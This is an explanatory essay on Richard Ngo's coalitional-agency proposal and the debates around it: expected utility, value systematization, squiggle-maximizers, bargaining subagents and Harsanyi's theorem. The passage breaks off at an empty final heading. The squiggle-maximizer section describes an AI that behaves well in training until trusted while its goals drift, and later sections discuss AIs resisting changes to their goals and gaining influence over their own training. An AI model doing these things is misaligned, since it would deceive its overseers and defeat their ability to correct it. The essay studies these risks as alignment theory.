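# Richard Ngo's "Coalitional Agency" and the model of agents as coalitions of subagents

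## Utility maximizers and the argument that smarter agents have simpler goals

Coalitional agency is the view that an intelligent agent consists of subagents, parts that have their own beliefs and goals, cooperate and compete with one another, and may have subagents themselves. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2024 as an alternative to the usual picture of an ideal agent, which pursues a single goal with perfect consistency. Ngo previously worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI. He is now independent and, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, studies how subagents combine into larger agents and how the larger agents change their parts' values.

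### Expected utility and the VNM axioms

The usual formal model of an agent is the expected utility maximizer, which has probabilities for beliefs and a utility function for goals. The utility function gives each outcome a number. To evaluate an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total.

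Suppose someone is choosing between the beach and a museum. A sunny day at the beach has utility 10 for her, a rainy one has utility 0, and the museum has utility 6 in any weather. If the chance of sun is 70%, the beach has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she goes to the beach. If the chance of sun falls to 50%, its expected utility falls to 5, so she goes to the museum.

The best-known argument that a rational agent should choose this way comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The expected utility formula goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to derive it from an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. In 1947 they proved that an agent whose preferences meet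 four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms, behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists the four. Under completeness, the agent can compare any two gambles: it prefers one or is indifferent. Under transitivity, an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Under continuity, if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (In the example, the museum is exactly as good as a beach trip with a 60% chance of sun.) The fourth axiom, independence, needs an exact statement. For any gambles A, B and C, and any probability p greater than 0 and at most 1:

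A is at least as good as B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

Here pA + (1 − p)C means a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the trip happens, and staying home has utility 2. With a 70% chance of sun, the beach plan is now worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5 and the museum plan 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The gap has halved, but the agent still prefers the beach. Independence is the axiom that a group of bargaining agents has most reason to reject.

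The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to use a theory like this. One can start from an agent's utilities and work out what it should prefer, or start from its preferences and derive the utilities. The VNM theorem is an example of the second, so the utility function summarizes consistent preferences, whatever they are about. An agent devoted to human welfare and one devoted to paperclips can both satisfy all four axioms. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a very intelligent agent to have simple goals. That claim needs a separate argument, which Ngo made in three posts before he proposed an alternative.

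### How scattered values turn into a few principles

The first post, *Value systematization* (2023), describes systematization as the process by which an agent comes to treat many goals as instances of fewer, simpler ones with a broader scope. Ngo took the pattern from science, where physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity and biologists came to see most animal behavior as an expression of traits that raise genetic fitness.

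Ngo's clearest example of values becoming simpler is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. They still value honesty and kindness, but mostly because these tend to promote welfare. This may not affect their behavior in ordinary situations, but it can change it a lot in unusual ones. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may begin to lie whenever a lie does more good.

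When people systematize their beliefs, they trade off simplicity against fit with the data, but with values, Ngo argued, they trade it off against conservatism, an agent's tendency to protect the goals it already has. Utilitarians weight simplicity heavily and accept some very counterintuitive conclusions as a result. A person who extends her concern from friends and family to strangers is also systematizing, but gives up much less. People also leave large parts of their lives unsystematized. Hardly anyone feels an urge to systematize their taste in food, for example, which is one reason Ngo warned against reading too much into moral examples.

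For AI, the worry is that a system learns a mix of welcome and unwelcome values in training and later recasts them in a way that sidelines the welcome ones. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might come to value gaining power over the world. The result could also be benign, such as general benevolence towards other agents. Ngo pointed to features of neural networks that might drive both sides of the tradeoff. Training is known to favor simple solutions, while gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes a network in small steps and so tends to preserve what is already there. He agreed that all this was very speculative.

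The meaning of "simple" is also unclear. One reader objected that general relativity is hardly simpler than Newtonian mechanics. Ngo replied that it is simpler than Newtonian mechanics plus ad hoc corrections for Mercury's orbit, but conceded that the relevant sense of "simple" is hard to define. He wondered whether the idea he wanted was really the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises.

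A more basic disagreement was about whether the old values go away at all. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Ngo posted, imagined an agent that loves two people, Alice and Bob, and understands the world perfectly. When it thinks about geopolitics, it may find it convenient to aim at general human prosperity, but only for the sake of Alice and Bob. On this view, the broad goal is a shortcut, and people who let it replace the original have drifted. Ngo accepted the example but replied that real agents do not understand the world perfectly, so their values are underdefined in many situations. Two moral rules may conflict, for instance, when the agent has no procedure for choosing between them, and systematizing supplies one. This seems a fair explanation of why an agent might want some systematization, but a weaker one of why the process should go very far, since an agent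 could also settle conflicts case by case, as most people do.

### The case for squiggle-maximizers

In 2024 Ngo took the idea to its limit in "A simple case for extreme inner misalignment". Inner misalignment occurs when an AI develops goals during training that differ from the ones its designers were trying to instil. The extreme version is the squiggle-maximizer, a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with some simple pattern meaningless to humans, such as molecules of a certain shape. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who prefers it to the older "paperclip maximizer" because readers thought humans had assigned the paperclip goal.

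Ngo presented the argument as the version of Yudkowsky's case that he wished he had known a few years earlier. He did not claim that it was new, that he endorsed it, or that Yudkowsky would endorse it.

The first premise is that more intelligent agents compress their representations. Ngo treated intelligence as roughly the ability to discover and exploit patterns. An agent that recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" plus a few details and discard the pixels, which is how a compression algorithm works. An agent also has to represent its goals, so Ngo assumed that the pressure to compress applies to them too.

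The second premise is that the simplest goals resemble squiggle-maximization. Ngo singled out two properties. A simple goal is decomposable: one can score the world by scoring many small pieces separately and adding up the results, without tracking how the pieces interact. It is also broad in scope. "Make as many squiggles as possible in this room" sounds modest, but the agent then needs a definition of a room, with all its edge cases. "In our lightcone", meaning the region of the universe that the agent's actions could ever reach, has a sharp physical definition. (An earlier draft used goals with no bounds at all, until the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate rationality constraints.)

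If the pressure to compress continues indefinitely, the two premises together suggest that AI goals will converge on something like squiggles. Training penalizes an AI for making squiggles when people wanted something else. But an AI that knows it is in training, and has almost any large-scale goal, has a reason to behave well until people trust it, so its good behavior depends very little on what the goal is. Techniques that push a network towards simplicity can then simplify the goal, and the AI can become steadily more misaligned while acting the same as before.

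Ngo saw a human parallel in the varieties of utilitarianism. Some utilitarians count a long list of goods as welfare, others count satisfied preferences, and hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. Extreme hedonic utilitarians talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, whether in human minds or elsewhere. This is close to squiggle-maximization, except that the squiggles produce happiness.

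Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the simplicity of the squiggles does not matter much, and that the goal could be giant mechanical clocks. His concern is that the result would have no value even from a very cosmopolitan point of view. Small patterns are a natural guess only because an agent that scores a point per item will make each item with as few resources as it can. When Ngo pressed him for a number, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and said he had never considered the question before that day. So an objection to Ngo's argument from simplicity does little to weaken Yudkowsky's broader view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would want worthless things.

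Other readers doubted that simple goals are physical patterns. One suggested that an agent might care about the behavior of abstract algorithms, and so fill the universe with computers. Another noted that an AI is, internally, a function from digital inputs to digital outputs, and that from this standpoint no arrangement of the physical universe is a simple target. Ngo himself had called claims about which goals are simplest vague and speculative, and the second premise seems weaker than the first.

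### Three objections and a refined argument

Ngo's third post offered a more systematic case, built around three objections to the simple one.

The first objection is that rederiving facts from compressed knowledge takes time. In principle one could deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model of particle physics, but it would take too long to be practical. Both humans and language models store huge numbers of facts they could in theory rederive, and a superintelligence would save time by doing the same. Ngo accepted this objection and changed his premise. He now proposed that greater intelligence makes representations more *systematic*, meaning that they form a hierarchy in which an agent could rederive the lower levels from simple representations at the top. For example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers facts about the park's animals, but she can now sort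 them into categories such as kin altruism and make better predictions about a newly arrived species. Ngo said he could not justify the new premise rigorously, and instead offered an analogy with organizations. He compared a mind with simple representations to a company with few employees, and a mind with systematic ones to a company with few competing power blocs.

The second objection is that beliefs may become systematic while goals stay messy, because beliefs have to match reality and goals do not. Ngo replied that the line between beliefs and goals is blurry, since wanting X is much like believing that X would be good. He also argued that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently, especially if it optimizes hard and so keeps running into cases its existing concepts do not cover. It can settle each case arbitrarily, which makes its concepts much more complex,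 or look for unifying principles, which means systematizing its goals.

The best criticism of the whole argument came from a commenter called sunwillrise, who argued that Ngo was using "simpler" in two senses. For example, an AI might have the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. If it becomes smarter and learns the concept of an even number, it can store its goal as "pick an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI makes the same choices as before. On this view, greater intelligence shortens the descriptions of nearly all goals and gives an agent no reason to adopt a different one.

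Ngo answered with a case where the translation fails. Suppose someone who believes the earth is flat wants to reach its edge. To keep that goal after learning the truth, he would have to maintain an elaborate imaginary world in which photographs from space are fakes and the laws of physics are wrong. He would more naturally adapt the goal to something simple in his new picture of the world, such as going into space or reaching the poles. Several old goals might become the same new one. A milder form of the problem arises for a goal about "air" once someone learns that air is a mixture of gases with no sharp boundaries.

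The even-number example seems to cover concepts that survive an advance in knowledge, and the flat-earth example those that don't.

Ngo's reply is therefore convincing only to the extent that an AI's early goals rest on concepts that a better science would discard. Even then, going into space is very different from making squiggles, and someone who once dreamed of reaching the earth's edge would still see the appeal of space.

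The third objection is that goals might become simpler without ever reaching the simplest form. Humans might stop the process before then, but Ngo thought this amounted to assuming that alignment will succeed. He put more weight on the possibility that AIs themselves would stop it. An agent that lets its goals change radically undermines its current goals, so it has a reason to resist, even if resisting makes it less capable. This reason does not weaken as the agent becomes more intelligent.

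Ngo had already made a similar point in *Value systematization*, arguing that a squiggle-maximizer would look alien and undesirable to its own earlier versions. He expected early human-level AIs to be, if anything, more conservative than people, because artificial networks are less limited in space and data than brains and so have less need to economize. He added that even a superintelligence would think in concepts at many scales, so "maximizing power" might be about as simple for it as any molecular pattern, and much closer to its earlier values.

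That example also shows why the objection offers little comfort, since conservatism is an argument against squiggles in particular, and an AI that wants power is still dangerous. AIXI, an idealized and uncomputable agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, weighs all computable hypotheses by simplicity and plans to maximize reward. Ngo called his point about conservatism an intuition, but he thought it strong enough to ask what an ideal agent would look like if preserving existing goals mattered as much as simplicity. His first answer was the coalitional frame, a set of assumptions about how goals inside an agent bargain and change.

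### Minds made of parts

The idea that a mind is made of many smaller parts is much older. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a well-known version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where intelligence arises from the interaction of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner later developed a related idea, shard theory, to explain how values form through learning. For example, a baby that enjoys juice first acquires a reflex to grab juice it can see, then learns to turn around for juice behind it, and eventually has a "juice shard" that bids for plans involving juice, competing with shards that have other aims.

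Ngo was broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but he thought its proponents overlooked the possible effects of systematization. Negotiations between shards might produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power, as happens to honesty in the person who becomes a utilitarian. He was therefore skeptical of using shards as evidence that the risk from AI is low.

In a March 2024 comment, Ngo wrote more bluntly that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis, and that it mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics. Its advocates had insisted that shards are not full subagents, and had compared most of them to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo wanted a spectrum from heuristic to agent, in which heuristics combine into subagents, and those into larger subagents, with more goal-directed behavior at each level. He credited this idea to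 Minsky. He thought the most interesting question was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards, and that shard theorists were too busy rebutting the utility-maximizer picture to ask it. Turner disputed part of this, saying that the shard view, as he understood it, focuses heavily on how smaller shards make up intelligence, including agency. But he agreed that the account had a substantial gap in the middle, and said he had burned out before he could get past the introductory material.

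## The 2024 post and its three assumptions

*Coalitional agency* (2024) is Ngo's own account of how goals combine into an agent. He posted it on LessWrong that summer as a sequel to his argument about squiggle-maximizers. The post contains no theorems or experiments, and he described its ideas as speculative and vague. He hoped to formalize them later and use them to make predictions.

### Keeping goals while concepts change

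Ngo explained conservatism with instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that agents with very different aims will tend to share some intermediate ones, such as preserving their goals. Ngo allowed that changing a goal may occasionally be useful. But an agent that has changed its goal will judge the result by the new one, so it will never want to change back.

As with the flat-earth believer, the difficulty is that an agent's concepts change as it learns. Ngo's new example is a medieval theist who wants above all for his soul to go to heaven and not to hell. As he becomes smarter, he realizes that souls, heaven and hell do not exist. He could drop the goal or adapt it to something that still makes sense, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If he could not change it, he would have to make every decision by asking what would save his soul if God did exist, and these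 hypotheticals would become more and more convoluted.

The theist's new knowledge does not tell him which adaptation to choose. Avoiding torture preserves his fear of suffering, but he might instead hold on to his sense of duty or his love of the church. Ngo's proposal was to treat such a choice as the outcome of a negotiation. He made three assumptions:

1. An agent's goals act as subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation. A goal has something like a sense of self-preservation.
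2. The agent also has a meta-level goal, a goal about its goals, of making them more systematic. This goal bargains with the object-level goals, the ones about the world, and the bargaining shapes how the object-level goals develop.
3. External incentives do not dominate the agent's behavior, but they affect the bargaining positions of its goals and how easily those goals can make binding agreements.

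Ngo called the combination the coalitional frame. He did not think any of the assumptions was obvious, and he raised an objection to each.

### Whether goals can bargain

Subagents need some understanding of their position to bargain. In 2024, researchers were still debating whether AI systems have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and their circumstances, so attributing it to parts of an AI was even more speculative. Ngo replied that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without treating the parts as somewhat aware. He also expected the dynamics inside one type of agent to recur in others, at many scales. He found the assumption plausible for high-level subagents, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, and progressively less plausible at lower levels.

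In a later comment on how his view differs from shard theory, Ngo wrote that many important subagents are so sophisticated that almost any description of one would also have to describe a whole human. They share many facts and experiences, so he did not mean that they are separate beings. Their sophistication makes it more plausible that they bargain with each other, but it also makes it harder to show that an AI contains them. People find it natural to talk about inner conflict this way, but that is only weak evidence that a neural network has such subagents.

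Even if an AI's goals do bargain, the outcome may not matter, because gradient descent updates the network according to its own biases, regardless of any bargain. Ngo answered that in the long term AIs will probably gain influence over their own training, and that he could see a wide range of ways this could happen. The frame therefore fits a capable future AI better than a network early in training, whose goals would have partly formed before it could influence the process.

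The idea of a single systematizing goal may also be too simple. In another comment, Ngo observed that the fear of death seems to systematize many smaller childhood fears, and that this happens far less consciously than becoming a utilitarian. He pictured the mind as two overlapping inverted pyramids, one resting on a few visceral motives and the other on a few philosophical ones. The philosophical side tries to systematize what it can observe of the visceral side, but it either cannot see the deepest parts or fights them when it can. He said he was confused about how this works.

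### What makes a promise between selves binding

Agreements between subagents are harder to defend. A contract between two companies holds because a court can enforce it, but a mind may have nothing that enforces agreements between its parts. Ngo pointed out that a later self can be under huge pressure to break an earlier self's promise, especially if the earlier self was badly mistaken and keeping the promise now requires a great sacrifice. Suppose the theist, while he still believes, resolves to spend a tenth of his lifetime earnings on masses for his soul. Years later he is rich and thinks that masses do nothing, so it is unclear why he should still pay for them.

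Some decision theorists would answer by appealing to prediction. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other people's predictions of it. In the usual example, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if she foresees that he will pay her once they reach town. In town he gains nothing further by paying, but under FDT he should pay anyway, because a driver who judges character well would have left behind someone who wouldn't pay.

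Ngo thought this reasoning fails between past and future selves, because the earlier self is usually not smart enough to predict accurately whether the later one will keep the commitment. If the young theist cannot tell whether his older self will be faithful, his cooperation does not depend on what the older self actually does, so the rich man loses nothing by defaulting.

Ngo suggested an argument from symmetry instead. If I break my past self's commitments, I have no reason to expect my future self to keep mine. All the selves do better if they can trust one another, so keeping commitments might be a Schelling point, an arrangement that separate parties settle on without communicating because it stands out. Ngo said only that this was "not implausible", and he made it a key goal of his research agenda to find out whether such a point exists and what it looks like.

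The argument has gaps. Breaking a promise today does not cause a future self to break one, and is at most evidence that selves of this kind break promises. The rich man can also point to a difference between himself and the youth, whose promise rested on a false belief. A rule of keeping every promise except those made in gross error is as symmetrical as a rule of keeping them all and seems just as natural, and it would not require him to pay for the masses. Symmetry therefore supports a general habit of self-trust better than it supports keeping demanding promises based on outdated ideas, the kind that a less intelligent subagent most needs the others to keep.

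Ngo later developed the idea into what he called the generational contract. Each generation, whether of humans or of AIs, wants the next one to treat it well. A huge number of coalitions could form from any starting point, including one of all the new agents against all the old, and the choice between them is partly arbitrary. But agents share a single history, while many futures are possible, so they can use that history to coordinate on a coalition that balances old interests against new ones. This helps explain which bargain would stand out, but a powerful newcomer's only motive to join is still the prospect of being old itself one day, and an AI that expects to control its successors may not worry about that.

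### Respecting past selves

Ngo found another clue in updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. In a standard thought experiment that illustrates UDT, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it pays an agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.

An agent that reasons from what it now knows will refuse, since paying can only lose it money. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays without needing to rewrite itself, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss. Ngo described the motivation for UDT as the idea that an agent should not want to change its own decision theory.

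Self-modification comes up again in versions of UDT that allow for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things an agent could work out but hasn't yet, such as a distant digit of pi. Garrabrant claimed that any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself becomes updateless. Ngo concluded that UDT's main prescription is in some sense "respect your past selves". He saw this as a way of reaching parts of coalitional agency from the other direction, by asking what later agents will freely choose rather than what earlier agents will commit them to.

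He noted the complication that UDT extends this respect to hypothetical past selves who never existed. The two cases also differ because the theist no longer has his earlier goal, while the agent in the thought experiment wants money both before and after the toss. UDT only requires that agent to stick to an earlier plan for a goal it still has. The parallel therefore shows why an agent might honor an earlier self's strategy, but gives much less reason to think it would keep serving that self's values.

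### Why starting points matter

If an agent's subagents do keep their agreements, its final goals depend heavily on its initial ones. Subagents that have influence early can lock it in, even if others later become far more intelligent. Ngo compared this to how his childhood goals still influence his behavior. Two AIs with the same abilities and knowledge could therefore end up with quite different goals if they started with different ones, whereas squiggle-maximizers converge on goals that look alike to humans wherever they start.

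Squiggle-maximization is still possible within the frame. As the systematizing goal's bargaining position grows stronger, the agent gives up more of its object-level goals. If that position becomes arbitrarily strong, the agent gives them up entirely and adopts whatever goal is simplest. Ngo hoped to characterize agency so that coalitional agents are the most natural kind and squiggle-maximizers are a special case that arises when coalitional dynamics break down badly. Someone who expects squiggles could accept this frame and think the systematizing goal will be very strong, since the frame includes no way to measure its strength.

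Ngo thought coalitions were more fundamental for several reasons. Garrabrant's work on geometric rationality had persuaded him that the result of bargaining need not obey the VNM axioms. He also saw himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves. Similarly, he saw the United States as a coalition of states that has balanced their rights against the benefits of central power ever since its founding. He felt that an ideal agent would keep such bargains. But the bargain between the states broke down in the Civil War, and an army restored the union.

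Yudkowsky might object that such bargains break down among agents much smarter than humans. Ngo responded that greater intelligence opens up many more deals from which everyone gains. He can usually fulfil the wishes of his past selves while giving up very little, because he now knows more and has more resources, and he hoped that AIs would treat humans the same way. He rightly warned against wishful thinking here, since an AI that could easily help humans would still need some reason to do so.

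### What follows for alignment

Ngo drew two implications for alignment. AIs themselves may resist becoming squiggle-maximizers if their object-level goals have enough bargaining power. Safety measures may also help even if an AI can subvert them, because they can change the balance of the negotiations inside it.

His example of the second is an AI with one subagent that shares human values and several that do not. The human-aligned subagent could easily warn people about the others. Because the others know this, it has more influence over what the AI does, even if it never warns anyone.

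This is the most original practical idea in *Coalitional agency*, since it suggests that a reporting channel could be useful even if no one used it. It also requires a lot: training must have produced a subagent that shares human values, the other subagents must be unable to silence it, and all of them must understand the situation well enough for the threat to affect their behavior.

### Open problems and organizational rot

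Ngo proposed four directions for further work. One was to find an axiom to replace independence, perhaps by defining rationality by how an agent changes over time rather than by its preferences at one moment. He also asked whether coalitional agency approximates some formal solution to bargaining problems where agreements are hard to specify or enforce. Several such solutions already exist, and he noticed that one of them, ROSE values, comes from rejecting an axiom somewhat like independence.

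The parallel with UDT led Ngo to want thought experiments in which coalitional agency provides the same benefits as UDT. He wondered whether it would also suffer from commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit before the others do, possibly before thinking things through.

Ngo's fourth direction began from a problem in his own model. The economist Robin Hanson had written about organizational rot, in which an organization becomes more and more dysfunctional as it loses its modularity, so that one part can no longer work or change without disturbing the rest. Ngo admitted that coalitional agency causes the same problem, because many subagents weigh in on each decision. A competent coalition therefore needs some way to stay modular.

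Ngo suggested drawing clear boundaries between the subagents' responsibilities, or reorganizing the subagents from time to time. But they have little reason to trust that a reorganization from the top will serve their interests. He wondered whether they might put more trust in a process that removes inconsistencies locally, a few at a time.

One commenter, drawing loosely on introspection and models of human subagents, doubted that the loss of modularity is itself the problem. The commenter argued that when boundaries erode, subagents compete to get around them and their dealings become closer to zero-sum, but if they are deliberately given a say, they may negotiate and find productive compromises. This is plausible for a few large decisions, but consulting every subagent about small ones would still take effort.

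### Reception and later use

Another reader complained that Ngo's aim was unclear, because he seemed to be offering both a pragmatic model of agency and a general theory of it. The reader added that Ngo had justified coalitions only as a way to reduce the problems of other kinds of agent, and had not explained what a goal is. The definition matters because the claim that goals bargain is fairly natural if a goal is something like a worldview, but very strange if it is a single learned preference.

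A more sympathetic reader offered historical empires as further examples. The Persian and Roman empires were lenient towards local religions and customs, and often gave communities stronger guarantees than they could have expected if independent. The reader thought that evolution favors such cooperation at every scale, and that well-coordinated coalitions would detect and destroy power-seekers early. But the reader added in a footnote that the leniency was for those who surrendered, and also conceded that a coalitional superintelligence might respect human values no more than humans respect those of ants. The empires set their terms after winning, so they are a poor guide to how a weaker party could hold a stronger one to a bargain.

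Ngo soon corrected his idea of conservatism after Garrabrant convinced him that it combined two things: obligations to the interests of agents that already exist, and the assumption that large agents grow from the bottom up, by merging smaller ones, rather than from the top down, by creating new subagents. Ngo said he mainly meant the obligations. The distinction weakens the comparison with the United States, because the states existed first and could set conditions for joining, while a subagent that a larger mind creates for its own purposes starts with no such agreement.

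Later writers have mostly cited coalitional agency as one alternative to the VNM picture. SJ Beard's *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026) warned against assuming that AI systems must end up as utility maximizers. In July 2026 a commenter, Edward, replied that VNM coherence has more to do with rationality than with agency, and listed coalitional agency among the accounts of agency that don't rely on it. Beard agreed, but thought people often tacitly assume that agents will inevitably seek to become rational. Ngo's proposal concerns both rationality and agency, since he wanted to describe how minds develop and how an ideal agent would behave.

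Anna Salamon's *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024), which links to Ngo's post, drew a longer discussion. Salamon suspected that several simple mathematical models of a mind can each reinforce themselves for a time in those who imitate them. One possible example was an economy, which has no fixed utility function because its members gain and lose influence, but still gets better at optimizing.

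Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, cited Ngo and Garrabrant for the view that VNM rationality may not hold when agents combine and want to be fair to one another. He suggested that agents face some pressure to avoid exploitable preferences, but that stronger pressures may come from having parts and from being part of something bigger. Someone, apparently Ngo, agreed in a reply but expected to find a single clean and elegant replacement for VNM rather than a set of roughly equal alternatives. Salamon answered that nature often has several stable solutions to a problem, such as eyes and sonar.

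Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that most of this conflicted with VNM. In his view, an agent is roughly VNM-rational if nobody can offer it a series of bets that guarantees a loss. It can pass that test even if it doesn't represent a utility function and cares about how its own mind runs. By this standard, an agent could have competing subagents and still count as a utility maximizer. But he made an exception for the independence axiom. He found Garrabrant's work on it interesting and agreed that a mind trying to be fair to its parts might depart from VNM.

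## Whether a coalition of utility maximizers is itself a utility maximizer

In March 2025 Ngo returned to Garrabrant's objection to the independence axiom and asked what a coalition of expected utility maximizers would look like. He proposed that it is better understood as a procedure for making decisions, which may have no utility function at all. He found the standard answer unsatisfactory, which is that the members would become one larger expected utility maximizer with a utility function that combines theirs.

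### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard answer rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that each member of a group satisfies the VNM axioms, that the group's own preferences satisfy them too, and that the group respects unanimity. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, the group is too. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

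U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Because the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, its expected utility for a gamble can depend only on theirs. A half-and-half mixture of two gambles gives each member the average of that member's expected utilities for the two, and the same is true of the group because it obeys the VNM axioms. Mixtures in other proportions give correspondingly weighted averages. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

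Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount that the economist Amartya Sen later criticized his result as hardly relevant to social ethics. Ngo instead disputes the assumption that a group should satisfy the VNM axioms.

### Dividing a cake

In Ngo's main example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If they share one cake and Alice gets a fraction a, her utility is a and Bob's is 1 − a. Suppose they merge into an agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of w and Bob's a weight of 1 − w. It maximizes

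wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)a.

If w is more than 1/2, the total rises with a, so Alice gets the whole cake. If w is less than 1/2, Bob gets it. At exactly 1/2 the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give all of Alice's cake to Bob.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake. But an expected utility maximizer can never prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of their utilities. The loser would also have a strong incentive to back out.

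A different rule, the Nash bargaining solution, does favor the toss. It picks the option with the highest product of the members' expected utilities, each measured as the gain over what that member would get without a deal (here, nothing). The product is 1 × 0 = 0 if one person is sure to get the whole cake, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if a fair coin toss decides who gets it.

This violates independence. The two sure outcomes tie at 0, so mixing each of them half and half with "Bob gets everything" should produce another tie. But one of the mixtures is the coin toss, which scores 0.25, and the other is simply Bob getting everything, which scores 0. (Cutting the cake in half also scores 0.25, so the toss is only useful for a cake that nobody can cut.)

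Nash bargaining is central to what Garrabrant calls geometric rationality. In his definition an agent has several utility functions, each with a weight. It combines their expected values by a weighted geometric average, raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. An agent with a single utility function is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, so VNM rationality is a special case.

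### The case against independence

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance he will get a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and she likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since he already does so well in the 80% of cases where he gets it.

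Suppose his utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 4 and 10, and hers are 3, 2 and 2. The product rule then gives the couple's ranking:

| Plan | His expected utility | Her expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.04 |

No weighted sum with fixed weights can rank the plans this way, because the California part adds the same amount to each of the last two plans.

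The usual defense of independence is that people who violate it can be exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* gives the strongest version of this argument, based on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Before the couple hear about the job, someone could charge them a small fee to make Atlanta their fallback instead of Boston. If the job fell through, they would be choosing between only the two cities, and would pay again to switch back to Boston. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. An agent that also considers what is no longer possible can violate independence and still avoid exploitation by sticking to its plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice.

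Garrabrant's couple do this. When the job falls through, they refuse to pay for Boston because they are following the policy they chose before they knew the outcome. The same updateless reasoning leads an agent to hand over $100 after losing a coin toss. It prevents the exploitation, but the husband has to live in Atlanta for the sake of a life in California that he never got. A single mind might accept this, but in a coalition it raises Ngo's earlier problem of why a member should keep a promise that no longer benefits it.

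Individuals also violate independence. Most people would take a sure million euros over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* describes the axiom's conflict with such seemingly rational preferences as the standard objection to it. Garrabrant's objection is more radical because it involves an agent that prefers a lottery to every one of its possible prizes.

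One critic proposed treating "Atlanta after the job fell through" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". With separate utilities for the two, the couple satisfies the VNM axioms again. This always works, but if outcomes can include whatever else might have happened, the axioms rule out very little. Another critic suggested that the couple move to Boston and the husband compensate his wife. Garrabrant agreed that this would be better if people could freely transfer utility, and said he had chosen a large, lifelong decision because it would be hard to compensate for.

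*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* takes the opposite view to Garrabrant's. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.) The post argues that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition that equality deserves its own term, so if they conflict, we should drop the term. It adds that intuitions about sharing out goods may be a poor guide to sharing out utility. This objection applies to Ngo's cake example, which treats the two as the same.

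### How much depends on linear utility

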